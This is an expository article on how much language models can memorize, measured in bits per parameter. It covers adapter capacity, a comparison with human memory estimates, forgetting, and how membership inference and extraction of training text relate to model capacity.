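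Large language models are normally trained on far more text than they could store word for word. English text takes roughly 4 or 5 bits per token to encode, so a model that stores 3.5 bits per parameter would be full after less than one token per parameter. Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and many later models have had far more. Such a model can't have stored most of its training text verbatim, although it may have stored particular passages.

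In their 2025 preprint, Morris and colleagues wrote that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills. They presented a later version, *How much can language models memorize?*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. In its summary, they dropped the word and wrote only that unintended memorization decreases as models begin to generalize. This is a better description because the capacity experiments compared models trained on different amounts of data. Grokking usually means a delay during training, in which a model fits its training examples early and does well on new ones only much later.

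### Room to memorize does not mean memorizing

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) directly tested the connection between capacity and grokking. They trained small two-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The models saw half of the possible problems during training and had to solve the rest.

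Song and Ye measured how much these models could memorize by replacing the correct answers with random labels and adding up the bits saved compared with uniform guessing. Capacity rose by 0.785 bits for each extra parameter, or 0.83 if the fitted line has to pass through zero. For division modulo 113, the training half has 6,328 problems. Storing their answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, which requires about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each.

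Many models with more than enough capacity to memorize all the answers learned to divide without the delay that characterizes grokking. Consistent grokking began only in larger models, around the size at which memorizing random labels became as fast as learning to divide. Predictions based on where the two learning times crossed were about 48% too high, though they ranked the tasks almost perfectly.

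A model can therefore generalize long before its capacity is full. Unlike web text, modular division has a compact exact solution, so this finding does not refute the explanation of the text results. But it shows that capacity alone is not enough to predict whether a model will memorize or generalize, because the speed of each kind of learning also matters.

### Adapters

Developers often customize a model by freezing its parameters and training a small add-on, an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix in the model. The adapter's rank sets how thin they are. For a matrix with 192 rows and 768 columns, a rank-5 adapter has 5 × (192 + 768) = 4,800 parameters, compared with 147,456 in the matrix itself.

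Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same 704-bit random sequences to measure how much adapters can store. They attached the adapters to a model with 2.2 million parameters already trained on Wikipedia text, and also trained the whole model for comparison. The table shows bits stored per trainable parameter after different amounts of training.

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
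|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, feed-forward parts, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, attention parts, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The figure for the whole model is close to the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found at 32-bit precision. Most adapters stored less per parameter, and the amount depended on where they were placed. An adapter on the feed-forward parts stored 1.5 times as much as one of nearly the same size on the attention parts. Prompt tuning, which trains artificial tokens to put in front of the input, stored almost nothing.

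The frozen model can also make an adapter's measured storage too low. When Tan and colleagues attached the rank-16 adapter to a model with random parameters, the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter by their measure. A language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In the random model, the scores were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%, which saves at most half of each token's 11 bits. When the researchers added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter's total rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the same adapter stored on the model trained on Wikipedia text.

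They also tested adapters on existing language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from Alibaba, a rank-1 adapter with 550,000 parameters gave these results after 16,000 steps:

| Sequences | Share of bits stored | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 98% | 1.01 |
| 1,600 | 93% | 1.91 |
| 3,200 | 54% | 2.22 |
| 6,400 | 0% | 0 |

The 98% is almost the highest score possible. As with the names in the biographies, even a perfect model needs about 10 bits (log₂ 800) to identify each sequence, so it can save at most 694 of the 704 bits.

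The zero results partly from the scoring method. Qwen is built to predict ordinary text, so encoding a random sequence took 1,068 bits before the adapter was trained. The score counts only savings below 704 bits, and with 6,400 sequences the adapter never got below that level. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses sequences an adapter has only partly learned.

A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, of random data. A shared adapter could therefore contain a lot of private information, even if the file is small.

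Ordinary training may use very little of a model's capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions, once by showing it the correct answers and once with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's correct answers. Both versions reached about 94% accuracy on new problems. To isolate what each adapter had stored about its own 2,000 examples, the researchers compared the bits it saved on those examples with the bits it saved on new ones, then corrected for differences in difficulty using adapters trained on other additions. The adapter shown correct answers had stored about 193 bits and the one trained with GRPO about 57, though each could probably have held more than 4 million.

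### The smallest model that gets everything right

Capacity measured on a model trained on more facts than it can store includes partial knowledge. Basareh and colleagues used a stricter test, which a model passed only if it answered every question correctly for 50 training steps in a row. For each set of random facts, they halved the width of a one-layer transformer until it failed, then searched between the last success and the first failure for the smallest width that passed. This method gave their figure of just over 2 bits per parameter.

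They emphasize instead that the width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, from about 10 for 1,560 facts to 20 for 49,920. They conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width, which sounds far better than a fixed number of bits per parameter.

The two descriptions are compatible. The embedding table has one row per entity, and the length of a row is the model's width, so adding entities adds rows whatever the width. With n entities to choose from, the three facts about each one take 3 × log₂ n bits. For 16,640 entities that is 42 bits per row, so at 2.1 bits per parameter a row needs 20 numbers. A constant number of bits per parameter would therefore make the required width grow logarithmically with the number of entities.

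The experiments are more informative about training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, storing twice as many facts took nearly three times as many parameters outside the table. When they also tuned several other settings, including how the learning rate declined over time, this disproportionate increase disappeared. They also found that training slowed dramatically near the smallest workable width, so a researcher who stopped early would wrongly conclude that the model was too small.

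Adding layers helped less than adding width. At a fixed width of 8, the largest set a model could memorize grew more slowly than the number of layers. The deeper models typically used 77% to 91% of the 40,000 available training steps, compared with 51% for one layer, so longer training might narrow the gap.

### Why the answers run from under 1 to about 4

The main results do not agree on a single constant:

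| Source | What the network stored | Parameters counted | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Random yes-or-no labels, all correct | One neuron's weights | 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels for short sequences | All | 0.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | All except unused tokens | 2–2.3 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all correct | All | 2.0–2.2 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences | Adapter only | 2.0–3.4 |
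| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, 16-bit | All | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, 32-bit | All | 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, 32-bit | All | 3.95 |

Networks that process data other than text have capacities in the same range. In *Local Redundancy* (2026), memorization of synthetic data by models with 16-bit parameters levelled off at 1.7 bits per parameter for time series and 1.0 for image classification.

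The score for random strings counts every token, whereas the score for biographies counts only facts. This difference could account for most of the gap between 2 and 3.5 bits per parameter. Models that saw a single version of each biography stored almost 2 bits of fact per parameter, or roughly 53 bits per person. If they also memorized the wording, at up to 43 more bits per person, their total would have been about 3.5 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li did not measure this, so it is a guess.

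More training raises the number of bits stored per parameter, but it does not explain why that number is higher for random strings than for facts. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the whole model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, when it had trained on each sequence fewer than 400 times. The biography models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures.

Song and Ye found that the number of passes a model needed to learn its training data rose exponentially with the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. By their formula, a model needs about 37 passes to learn random labels that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 for labels that fill half. Their measurements stop at around half of capacity, but the trend suggests that the last part takes by far the longest to fill.

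Models can memorize items much faster when they have plenty of spare capacity. Tan and colleagues hid 36 random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, in the training data of a nearly empty adapter. The adapter stored an average of 4.5 bits of each number after 3 exposures, 18.9 after 12, and 23.8 after 48.

Earlier training can also speed up memorization. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), transformers that had memorized random binary sequences needed fewer exposures to memorize new ones, even though the sequences were unrelated. Large models could eventually memorize a sequence after seeing it once. The 1,000 exposures in the biography experiments therefore apply only to those models and their training, and a large model that has already learned a great deal may need far fewer.

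Measured capacity can be higher when partial recall counts. The Qwen adapter stored 1.91 bits per parameter when it knew 93% of the material and 2.22 when it knew 54%, so a test that required near-perfect recall would have given the lower figure. Similarly, a perceptron with four patterns per weight has almost no chance of learning every random label. But by Cover's formula it can produce about 2^(3.25d) different labellings, where d is the number of weights, so allowing errors raises the ceiling from 2 bits per weight to as much as 3.25.

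Tan and colleagues divide the bits stored by the adapter's parameters alone, although the adapter can't work without the frozen model. Including the frozen parameters would reduce the best LoRA result from 3.40 bits per parameter to 0.28. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring what an adapter file could reveal, because training doesn't change the frozen model. That reason doesn't apply to the embedding table, which Basareh and colleagues leave out of their parameter count.

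Less effective training is the most likely reason for Song and Ye's low figure. On a similar task with 96 entities and 96 relations, Basareh and colleagues' smallest successful model stored 1.8 bits per parameter. They searched for the best settings, whereas Song and Ye used one fixed training procedure. Song and Ye's models also had the more complicated type of feed-forward layer, which Allen-Zhu and Li found harder to train. No experiment has separated these causes.

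Basareh and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the random-string results. Morris and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so the models saw each sequence less often as the dataset grew. The total could have levelled off because training ended too soon, not because the models were full. The adapter results suggest that this wasn't the reason. After 128,000 steps, a rank-16 adapter had stored 620,000 bits when trained on 2,048 sequences and 653,000 bits when trained on 8,192, although it had seen each sequence in the smaller set four times as often. More training did raise the totals, but by the end, doubling the amount of training added only 2% to 4% for the whole model and the better adapters.

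### How firm the figures are

The perceptron's 2 bits per weight is an upper limit on perfect recall, since no training method can beat it for large sets of random patterns. The figures for transformers are lower bounds on what the networks could hold with better training. Basareh and colleagues reported the smallest models their search found, and Song and Ye took the highest totals from a limited range of dataset sizes. Some of the adapters on Qwen were still improving when training stopped. One rose from 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps to 2.53 after 64,000.

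The estimates for ordinary text are less reliable than those for random strings because they could be too high as well as too low. An imperfect reference model can make general knowledge look like memorization, which raises the estimate, and a reference model stronger than the trained one can hide real memorization, which lowers it.

The models trained in full on random strings to measure storage were all small. Morris and colleagues used models with at most about 20 million parameters for these measurements. They also used one with 1.5 billion, but to test predictions about membership inference. Tan and colleagues used a model of similar size to that one, but trained only an adapter with 1.15 million parameters. The biography experiments used models with up to 500 million parameters.

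At 3.5 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 28 billion bits, or 3.5 gigabytes. This figure extrapolates to a model 400 times larger than any in the random-string experiments. Capacity has grown roughly in proportion to size over the range researchers have tested, so the figure is a reasonable estimate of how much a large model could store if its developers trained it to memorize. It is much less reliable as an estimate of how much such a model has stored about its actual training text, most of which may have appeared only once or twice in training.

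## Does a language model remember more than a person?

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 to 29 billion bits. Landauer estimated that an adult stores about a billion bits. The two figures come from very different measurements, so it helps to look first at experiments that gave people and models similar material and a similar test.

### Shepard's test with language models

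In Shepard's test, participants picked a sentence they had seen over a new one 88% of the time. Orhan (2023) adapted this test for language models in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*. Orhan trained 19 existing models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in their original training data. For the test, Orhan paired each sentence with an unseen one from the same blogs and counted a model's answer as correct if its loss was lower on the sentence it had been trained on.

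After one exposure, every model beat Shepard's participants, and after two or three the scores were nearly perfect. Scores stayed very high when the unseen sentence was a paraphrase of the studied one or differed from it by one word, such as "duty" in place of "obligation". The one-word test may overstate memory, because a writer's own word often fits better than a substitute, and a model could choose it without having seen the sentence. Random words give cleaner evidence, because knowing English hardly helps to tell one random sequence of 25 words from another. The models still distinguished studied sequences from new ones after one exposure.

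Recall took more exposures. Orhan gave each model the first half of a sentence and checked whether it could produce the rest. No model came close to perfect recall after one exposure. After two, the best models did very well on ordinary sentences but were still near chance on random words. After three, most were nearly perfect on ordinary sentences, and the best also did well on random words.

The minimum-storage calculation used for pictures also works for these scores. Someone who chooses correctly 88% of the time needs to store at least 2.1 bits per sentence, and a model that chose correctly 99% of the time would need at least 5.6. Exact recall takes much more storage, about 50 bits to reproduce the last ten words of a sentence at about 5 bits a word. There is no human recall score from the same test for comparison.

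The conditions favoured the models. Orhan used about 20,000 training runs to find the settings that gave the best memory, including the learning rate, which nobody can adjust in a person. The first tests also came straight after the models had studied the sentences.

### One exposure in ordinary training

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured what a model retains from one exposure to a document in a realistic training run. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. For comparison, they used a version that the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had already released, which was trained on the same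 data in the same order without the insertions.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of new documents, with one document of each pair inserted once. Comparing losses, as Orhan did, would pick the seen document only 51.9% of the time, because some documents are much easier to predict than others and these differences outweigh the effect of one exposure. Subtracting the twin's result for the same document removed most of this variation and raised accuracy to 76.7% for random pairings and 85.4% for matched pairs, close to the 88% that Shepard's participants scored without a twin.

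On average, exposure shortened a document's code by 0.032 bits per token more than it shortened its partner's, or about 130 bits for a paper of 4,000 tokens. This trace is real but hard to detect in a single document. Even with the twin, a rule that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents correctly flagged only 3.8% of seen ones.

More exposures made research papers much easier to detect:

| Exposures | Average gain, bits per token | Seen papers caught, with 1% of unseen papers wrongly flagged |
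|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.23 | 79% |

The detection rates for repeated papers are rough, because each level had only about 100 pairs. The gain grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, reaching 1.05 bits per token after 32.

Orhan's near-perfect scores show how quickly a model can memorize when someone tunes its training for that purpose. In the OLMo run, by contrast, each inserted document was a tiny part of a large batch, and billions of tokens of other text usually followed it.

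### Newer comparisons mostly test the prompt

Several direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 put the material in the prompt, the text a model receives along with a question. The model can consult the whole prompt while it answers, as in an open-book exam. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so these experiments don't test the kind of storage measured in bits per parameter.

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model could repeat 20. The models were also nearly perfect on the other tasks, and telling them to imitate a person with limited memory often made little difference.

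Models share some human memory errors. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) found that models, like people, sometimes "remember" a word that was not on a list because it is related to words that were. People also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but the models did not.

Two studies tested memory for a whole novel, Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. In the first, *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024), 155 people judged which of two passages came earlier, an average of 7.5 days after finishing the book. With 50-word passages, they were right 64% of the time overall and 76% of the time when the passages were more than 25,000 words apart. The researchers also trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the text of nine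 books including this one, but the models' answers did not noticeably improve and stayed close to chance.

The second study, *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026), put the entire novel in the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model then did about as well as 97 human readers, and a 70-billion-parameter model did better than the readers at one range of distances.

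People clearly did better than the models that relied only on their parameters. This may be partly because the researchers cut the books into 5,000-word pieces for training, which gave the models little direct evidence of the order of the pieces, while people read the chapters in order. The models are also small by current standards, and a different training method might work better.

### Recognition, recall and their counterparts

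Orhan's recognition test is a form of membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. This corresponds to a person recognising which items are old and which are new. The recall test is a form of extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce training text. Extraction with a prompt corresponds to a person's recall from a cue.

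*TRAP* (2026) explains that membership inference and extraction both depend on the probability that a model gives to the true text. For membership inference, an investigator compares this probability with a reference and sets a threshold. For extraction, the investigator looks at what the model generates, which also depends on the prompt, how tokens are chosen and the number of attempts.

Recognition is easier than recall for models, as it was for the people in Standing's picture experiments. Morris and colleagues found cases where membership inference scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, although they could not extract any of the training texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) similarly notes that extracting a text shows it was in the training data, but that a model can be trained on a text that cannot be extracted.

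The comparison is also weaker because faint memories are harder to measure in people. An investigator can read the probability a model assigns to every token and detect a gain of 0.03 bits per token by averaging over thousands of tokens. A person gives only an answer, perhaps with a confidence rating, and the answer depends partly on how sure they need to be before they say they recognize something. Measuring an equally faint trace in a person would take a great many questions, and each question could change what the person remembers.

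Researchers can also train a twin of a model on the same data with one document left out. Nobody can do this with a person, and the nearest equivalent is a control group that takes the test without studying the material, as in many of the experiments Landauer used. A control group shows what people can guess on average, but not what a given participant would have answered without studying.

Extraction tests usually check whether a language model reproduces the exact wording of a text, whereas people tend to remember the meaning. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023) found that people increasingly summarized stories as they got longer. Someone who retold an entire plot in their own words would score almost nothing on a word-for-word test.

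### The totals on one scale

The table gives the main estimates in bits. The first three rows cover information that shows in behaviour, and the last two cover the physical store.

| What it measures | Bits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| What an adult remembers | 1 billion | Landauer's estimates, which range from 0.5 to 3.4 billion |
| Facts an 8-billion-parameter model could store | 16 billion | 2 bits per parameter, about 1,000 exposures to each fact |
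| Random strings an 8-billion-parameter model could store | 29 billion | 3.6 bits per parameter, trained until the total levels off |
| Strengths of an adult's synapses | 500 trillion | 100 trillion synapses, 5 bits each |
| File of an 8-billion-parameter model | 128 billion | 16 bits per parameter |

A billion bits is 125 megabytes, and 16 to 29 billion bits is 2 to 3.6 gigabytes. The model's capacity is therefore 16 to 29 times Landauer's round figure. The size at which a model could just hold a billion bits is

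1 billion ÷ 3.6 ≈ 280 million parameters, or 1 billion ÷ 2 = 500 million parameters

Landauer's lowest and highest totals widen this range to between about 140 million and 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, came in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. By this arithmetic, its largest version could hold about as much as an adult remembers, or several times more. Few of its users would have guessed that, which is a reason to examine what the totals include.

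### What the comparison leaves out

The model's figure is a maximum, measured on data that researchers chose to fill the model's memory, whereas Landauer's is what people learn in an ordinary life. Models store much less from ordinary training data. In the biography experiments, when seven-eighths of the text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored only about 0.05 bits of useful fact per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold 400 million bits, less than half of Landauer's figure, and a model would need 20 billion parameters to match it. A model with a trillion parameters would still hold 50 billion bits.

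The number of exposures matters just as much. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, or about 2 billion presentations. When the dataset had 8 million sequences, each one appeared about 250 times. After that training, one of their models had stored only about 55% of the total it reached with smaller datasets, and they expected the figure to keep rising with more training. Landauer's estimates come from experiments in which people usually studied the material briefly.

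The two totals also cover different kinds of knowledge. Landauer's billion bits include pictures and music as well as text, so the part that overlaps with an encyclopedia must be smaller, and a comparison limited to written facts would favour the model more. Including abilities such as riding a bicycle, recognizing a friend's walk or judging whether someone is joking would favour the person, but Landauer's figure leaves out physical skills, and nobody has a good estimate in bits for the other abilities.

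People also inherit structure that helps them learn, while a model's parameters start as random numbers. A model may therefore use some of its capacity to store regularities that evolution has already built into the brain. Zheng and Meister allow at most 6 billion bits for the genome. Adding all of it to Landauer's figure gives 7 billion bits, which a model with 1.9 to 3.5 billion parameters could hold. This correction is generous because much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

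The choice of alternative answers affects the human total much more than the model's. A model in the biography experiments scored 8.2 bits for knowing someone's university, but a person answering a true-or-false question about the same fact can show at most 1 bit. Assumptions can also raise the human total, as the random-code model did for Brady's picture scores.

Some of these corrections favour the person and some favour the model. They don't cancel out, so the original ratio doesn't hold, and the first two alone reverse the ranking for an 8-billion-parameter model.

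### Comparing synapses with parameters

The ranking also reverses if we compare physical storage capacity instead of functional content. At 500 trillion bits, the brain's synapses have nearly 4,000 times the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model's file. A model with 16-bit parameters would need about 31 trillion parameters to match the brain. But some estimates put the number of synapses as low as 10 trillion. If each synapse stores 5 bits, a model with about 3 trillion parameters would match that capacity. The largest models already have trillions of parameters, so even this ranking depends on which synapse count is right.

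Comparing the physical storage of one with the memories of the other can put either the brain or the model far ahead. The brain's synapses can store 17,000 times as many bits as the model could memorize, but the model's file holds 128 times as many bits as an adult remembers.

### Learning from each exposure

Language models are trained on far more words than people encounter. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) estimate that a typical English-speaking child encounters no more than 100 million words by the age of 12. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on up to 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much.

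A person seems to retain more from each word than a language model does. At Landauer's rate of about 1.2 bits retained per second of reading, someone who reads 200 words a minute retains about 0.4 bits per word. OLMo stored 0.032 bits per token after one exposure, or about 0.04 bits per word, which is roughly a tenth as much.

This comparison is rough. Landauer's readers took their tests minutes to days after reading, whereas OLMo had often read billions more tokens after a document by the end of the run. For documents inserted early, the average gain at its measured peak was 0.12 bits per token, or about 0.16 bits per word, which narrows the gap considerably. Banaei's method also subtracts any gain that applies equally to a similar document, so it misses some of what the model learned from the text. Orhan's models learned much faster under settings chosen for that purpose.

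The OLMo rate can't have applied throughout training. OLMo's earlier training covered 4 trillion tokens, and 0.032 bits per token would total 128 billion bits. A model with a billion parameters can hold perhaps 2 to 3.6 billion bits. Either most of these traces must have faded, or many of them must have contained the same information.

### Forgetting

When Orhan continued training a 6-billion-parameter model on news articles, its recall of the sentences it had studied fell steeply within about ten updates. Recall then declined more slowly and was still above chance after 100,000 updates. Recall of random words and random strings dropped to chance after about ten updates. Recognition lasted much longer, and the model could still tell studied sequences of random words from other random sequences after it could no longer recall them.

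Forgetting was slower in training at OLMo's scale. Banaei and colleagues found that the effect of one exposure had fallen to 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The true peaks were probably higher, because the first measurement came some time after each insertion. Still, the model forgot very slowly relative to how much it read afterwards. Each update covered about 2 million tokens, so 39% of the effect remained after at least 8 billion tokens of other text, dozens of times more than a child hears by the age of 12.

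Language models can forget even heavily repeated text once it stops appearing in training. In *Hubble* (2025), models began to forget passages they had seen 256 times. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that forgetting levels off at a baseline and that larger models forget less. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that the loss of newly learned facts follows a power law and is faster when each update uses a smaller batch of text.

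Human forgetting has a similar shape. Rubin and Wenzel found that a power law was one of the four simple curves that fit it best. Some human memories last for decades. Harry Bahrick and colleagues reported in 1975 that people recognized their old classmates' names and faces with 90% accuracy for the first 15 years, probably because they had learned them thoroughly and practised them over a long time. Similar curves can have different causes, though. If each memory faded at its own constant rate, the total amount remembered would also fall quickly at first and then level off.

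A language model loses stored knowledge only when someone changes its parameters, so a copy left on a disk for ten years stays intact. People, however, forget even when they aren't deliberately studying anything new.

Learning one fact at a time is much harder for models than learning many facts mixed together. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught an existing 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts in sequence, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled. After the last fact, the model could answer 1% of questions about the first 19 if training had repeated the same statement of each fact, and 46% if it had used 24 varied examples of each.

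In a further experiment, how well the model remembered a fact depended mostly on how it was taught later facts. After ten more facts, it correctly answered 44% to 48% of questions about the original fact if the later ones came with varied examples, and 8% to 9% if they came as repeated statements. How it had been taught the original fact made no clear difference.

Much of the apparent forgetting was a failure of retrieval. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact after training on repeated statements. In the median case, a statement of the fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. The study had no human group, but most people could probably learn 20 odd facts in a row without losing nearly all of the earlier ones.

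### Which claims hold

The best-supported claim is that a large model can retrieve more written facts than any one person. Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which many readers could not complete. People slow down at words they don't expect, so their reading times give an indirect measure of what they know. Judging by those times, language models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and the gap was wider for larger models. Oh and Linzen call this evidence preliminary, but it is consistent with the models' ability to answer questions on far more subjects than one person could study. Models can probably also reproduce more text word for word, since most people have never memorized even very famous documents.

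The evidence does not support the broader claim that a model has a larger memory than a person. The model's 16 to 29 billion bits are a capacity, and nobody has measured the most a person could learn. Landauer's billion bits are an estimate of what a person actually remembers, which should be compared with everything a large model holds from its actual training data. Nobody has measured that either.

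## Does capacity tell us whether training text can be extracted?

A model's capacity limits how much of its training text it can hold. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Spread evenly over the training text, its capacity of about 29 billion bits comes to

8 billion × 3.6 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

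or about a tenth of a bit for a passage of 50 tokens. Nobody could reconstruct a passage from so little.

But training doesn't spread the bits evenly. Suppose a large model needs 2.5 bits per token to encode a novel it has never seen. (The earlier figure of 4 or 5 bits is more typical of small models, which predict English less well.) To reproduce a 100,000-token novel exactly, the model would have to store 250,000 bits. The 29 billion bits could hold about 115,000 such novels, or about 58,000 at 5 bits per token. Even 115,000 novels would be less than 0.1% of the training text.

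The average is 0.002 bits per token whether the model stores a little information about all of its training text or 115,000 complete novels and nothing else.

### A law for the average excerpt

Morris and colleagues measured how membership inference gets harder as the training data outgrow the model. Their test sets a cutoff and guesses that every excerpt with a loss below it was in the training data. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged excerpts that really were in the data with the share of training excerpts that the test flags. A perfect test scores 1 and coin flips score 0.5. (F1 is not the same as accuracy. If half the excerpts come from the training data, answering "yes" every time scores 0.67.)

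The law they fitted is

F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 / (1 + e^(0.034(R − 33.14)))]

where R is the amount of training data relative to the model's capacity. The paper prints this ratio the other way up, but its constants would then make the score rise as the data grow, the opposite of what the researchers found. Read this way, the score starts near 1, falls along an S-shaped curve and levels off at 0.5.

They then used the law to choose dataset sizes for two larger models and checked its predictions. The excerpts were 64 tokens long.

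| Parameters | Training excerpts | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

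Morris and colleagues describe the predictions as generally within 1.5 points, but the two predictions of 0.75 were 4 and 9 points too high. The predictions still follow the overall trend well. The test works at 0.8 tokens per parameter, roughly where text fills the model's capacity, and barely works at 7. For the 8-billion-parameter model in their example, which was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, the law predicts a score of 0.5.

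Extraction followed a similar pattern. The researchers gave the models the first 32 tokens of an excerpt and checked whether they produced the rest. With very small training sets, the models reproduced every excerpt. As the sets grew, the success rate fell until it matched the rate for 10,000 excerpts the models had never seen. It stayed above zero because some continuations are easy to guess. General knowledge of the language could therefore account for all the successful extractions from these large sets.

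This result depends on unusually careful removal of duplicates, including the 1% to 2% of excerpts that became identical when cut to 64 tokens. The law also describes the average excerpt, and a loss cutoff is a weak test, as it was for OLMo.

A stronger test finds some signal where the law predicts none. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. To judge whether a text was in one model's training data, they compared that model's loss on the text with the losses of 128 other models, some trained on the text and some not. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter in one pass through the data, the test would pick a training text over an unseen one 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. Their texts averaged about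 400 tokens, which gave the test more evidence than a 64-token excerpt would.

Like Morris and colleagues, Hayes and colleagues could identify training texts that they could not realistically extract. They ranked texts by how likely their test judged them to be in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of the top 1,000 were. Even the easiest of these 713 to reproduce would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

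### Repeated text

Ordinary training collections contain many copies of some passages, and results for these passages differ greatly from those for the average excerpt. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on a public collection called the Pile. The researchers gave each model the start of a training passage, generated the most probable token at every step, and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly.

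In a sample weighted toward repeated and long passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share extracted by 19 percentage points. Passages that appeared hundreds of times in the training data were extracted far more often than those that appeared only a few times. Longer prompts also raised the share, from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450 tokens for the largest model, so a test with short prompts can miss much of the text a model has memorized.

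Better guessing doesn't explain these results. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, which had not trained on the Pile, completed about 6%.

Carlini and colleagues estimated from an unweighted sample that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile. The model had seen more than 50 tokens per parameter, so under the membership law, a test of whether the average excerpt was in the training data would do no better than chance. But capacity doesn't rule out the result. One percent of the Pile is about 3 billion tokens, or 8 billion bits at 2.5 bits per token, and a model with 6 billion parameters can hold about 22 billion bits.

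Repetition has such a large effect because a model needs to store a passage only once, but doing so shortens the code each time the passage appears. Storing a 50-token passage takes about 125 bits. This shortens the code for the whole training set by at most 125 bits if the passage appears once, and by up to 125,000 bits if it appears 1,000 times. Training that minimizes total code length will therefore tend to use capacity for repeated text first.

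Removing duplicates from training data can reduce how much of it a model reproduces. Of the passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, a model trained on a deduplicated version reproduced 1.2%, while a model trained on the original reproduced 3.6%. Deduplication didn't help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, probably because near-copies remained in the data.

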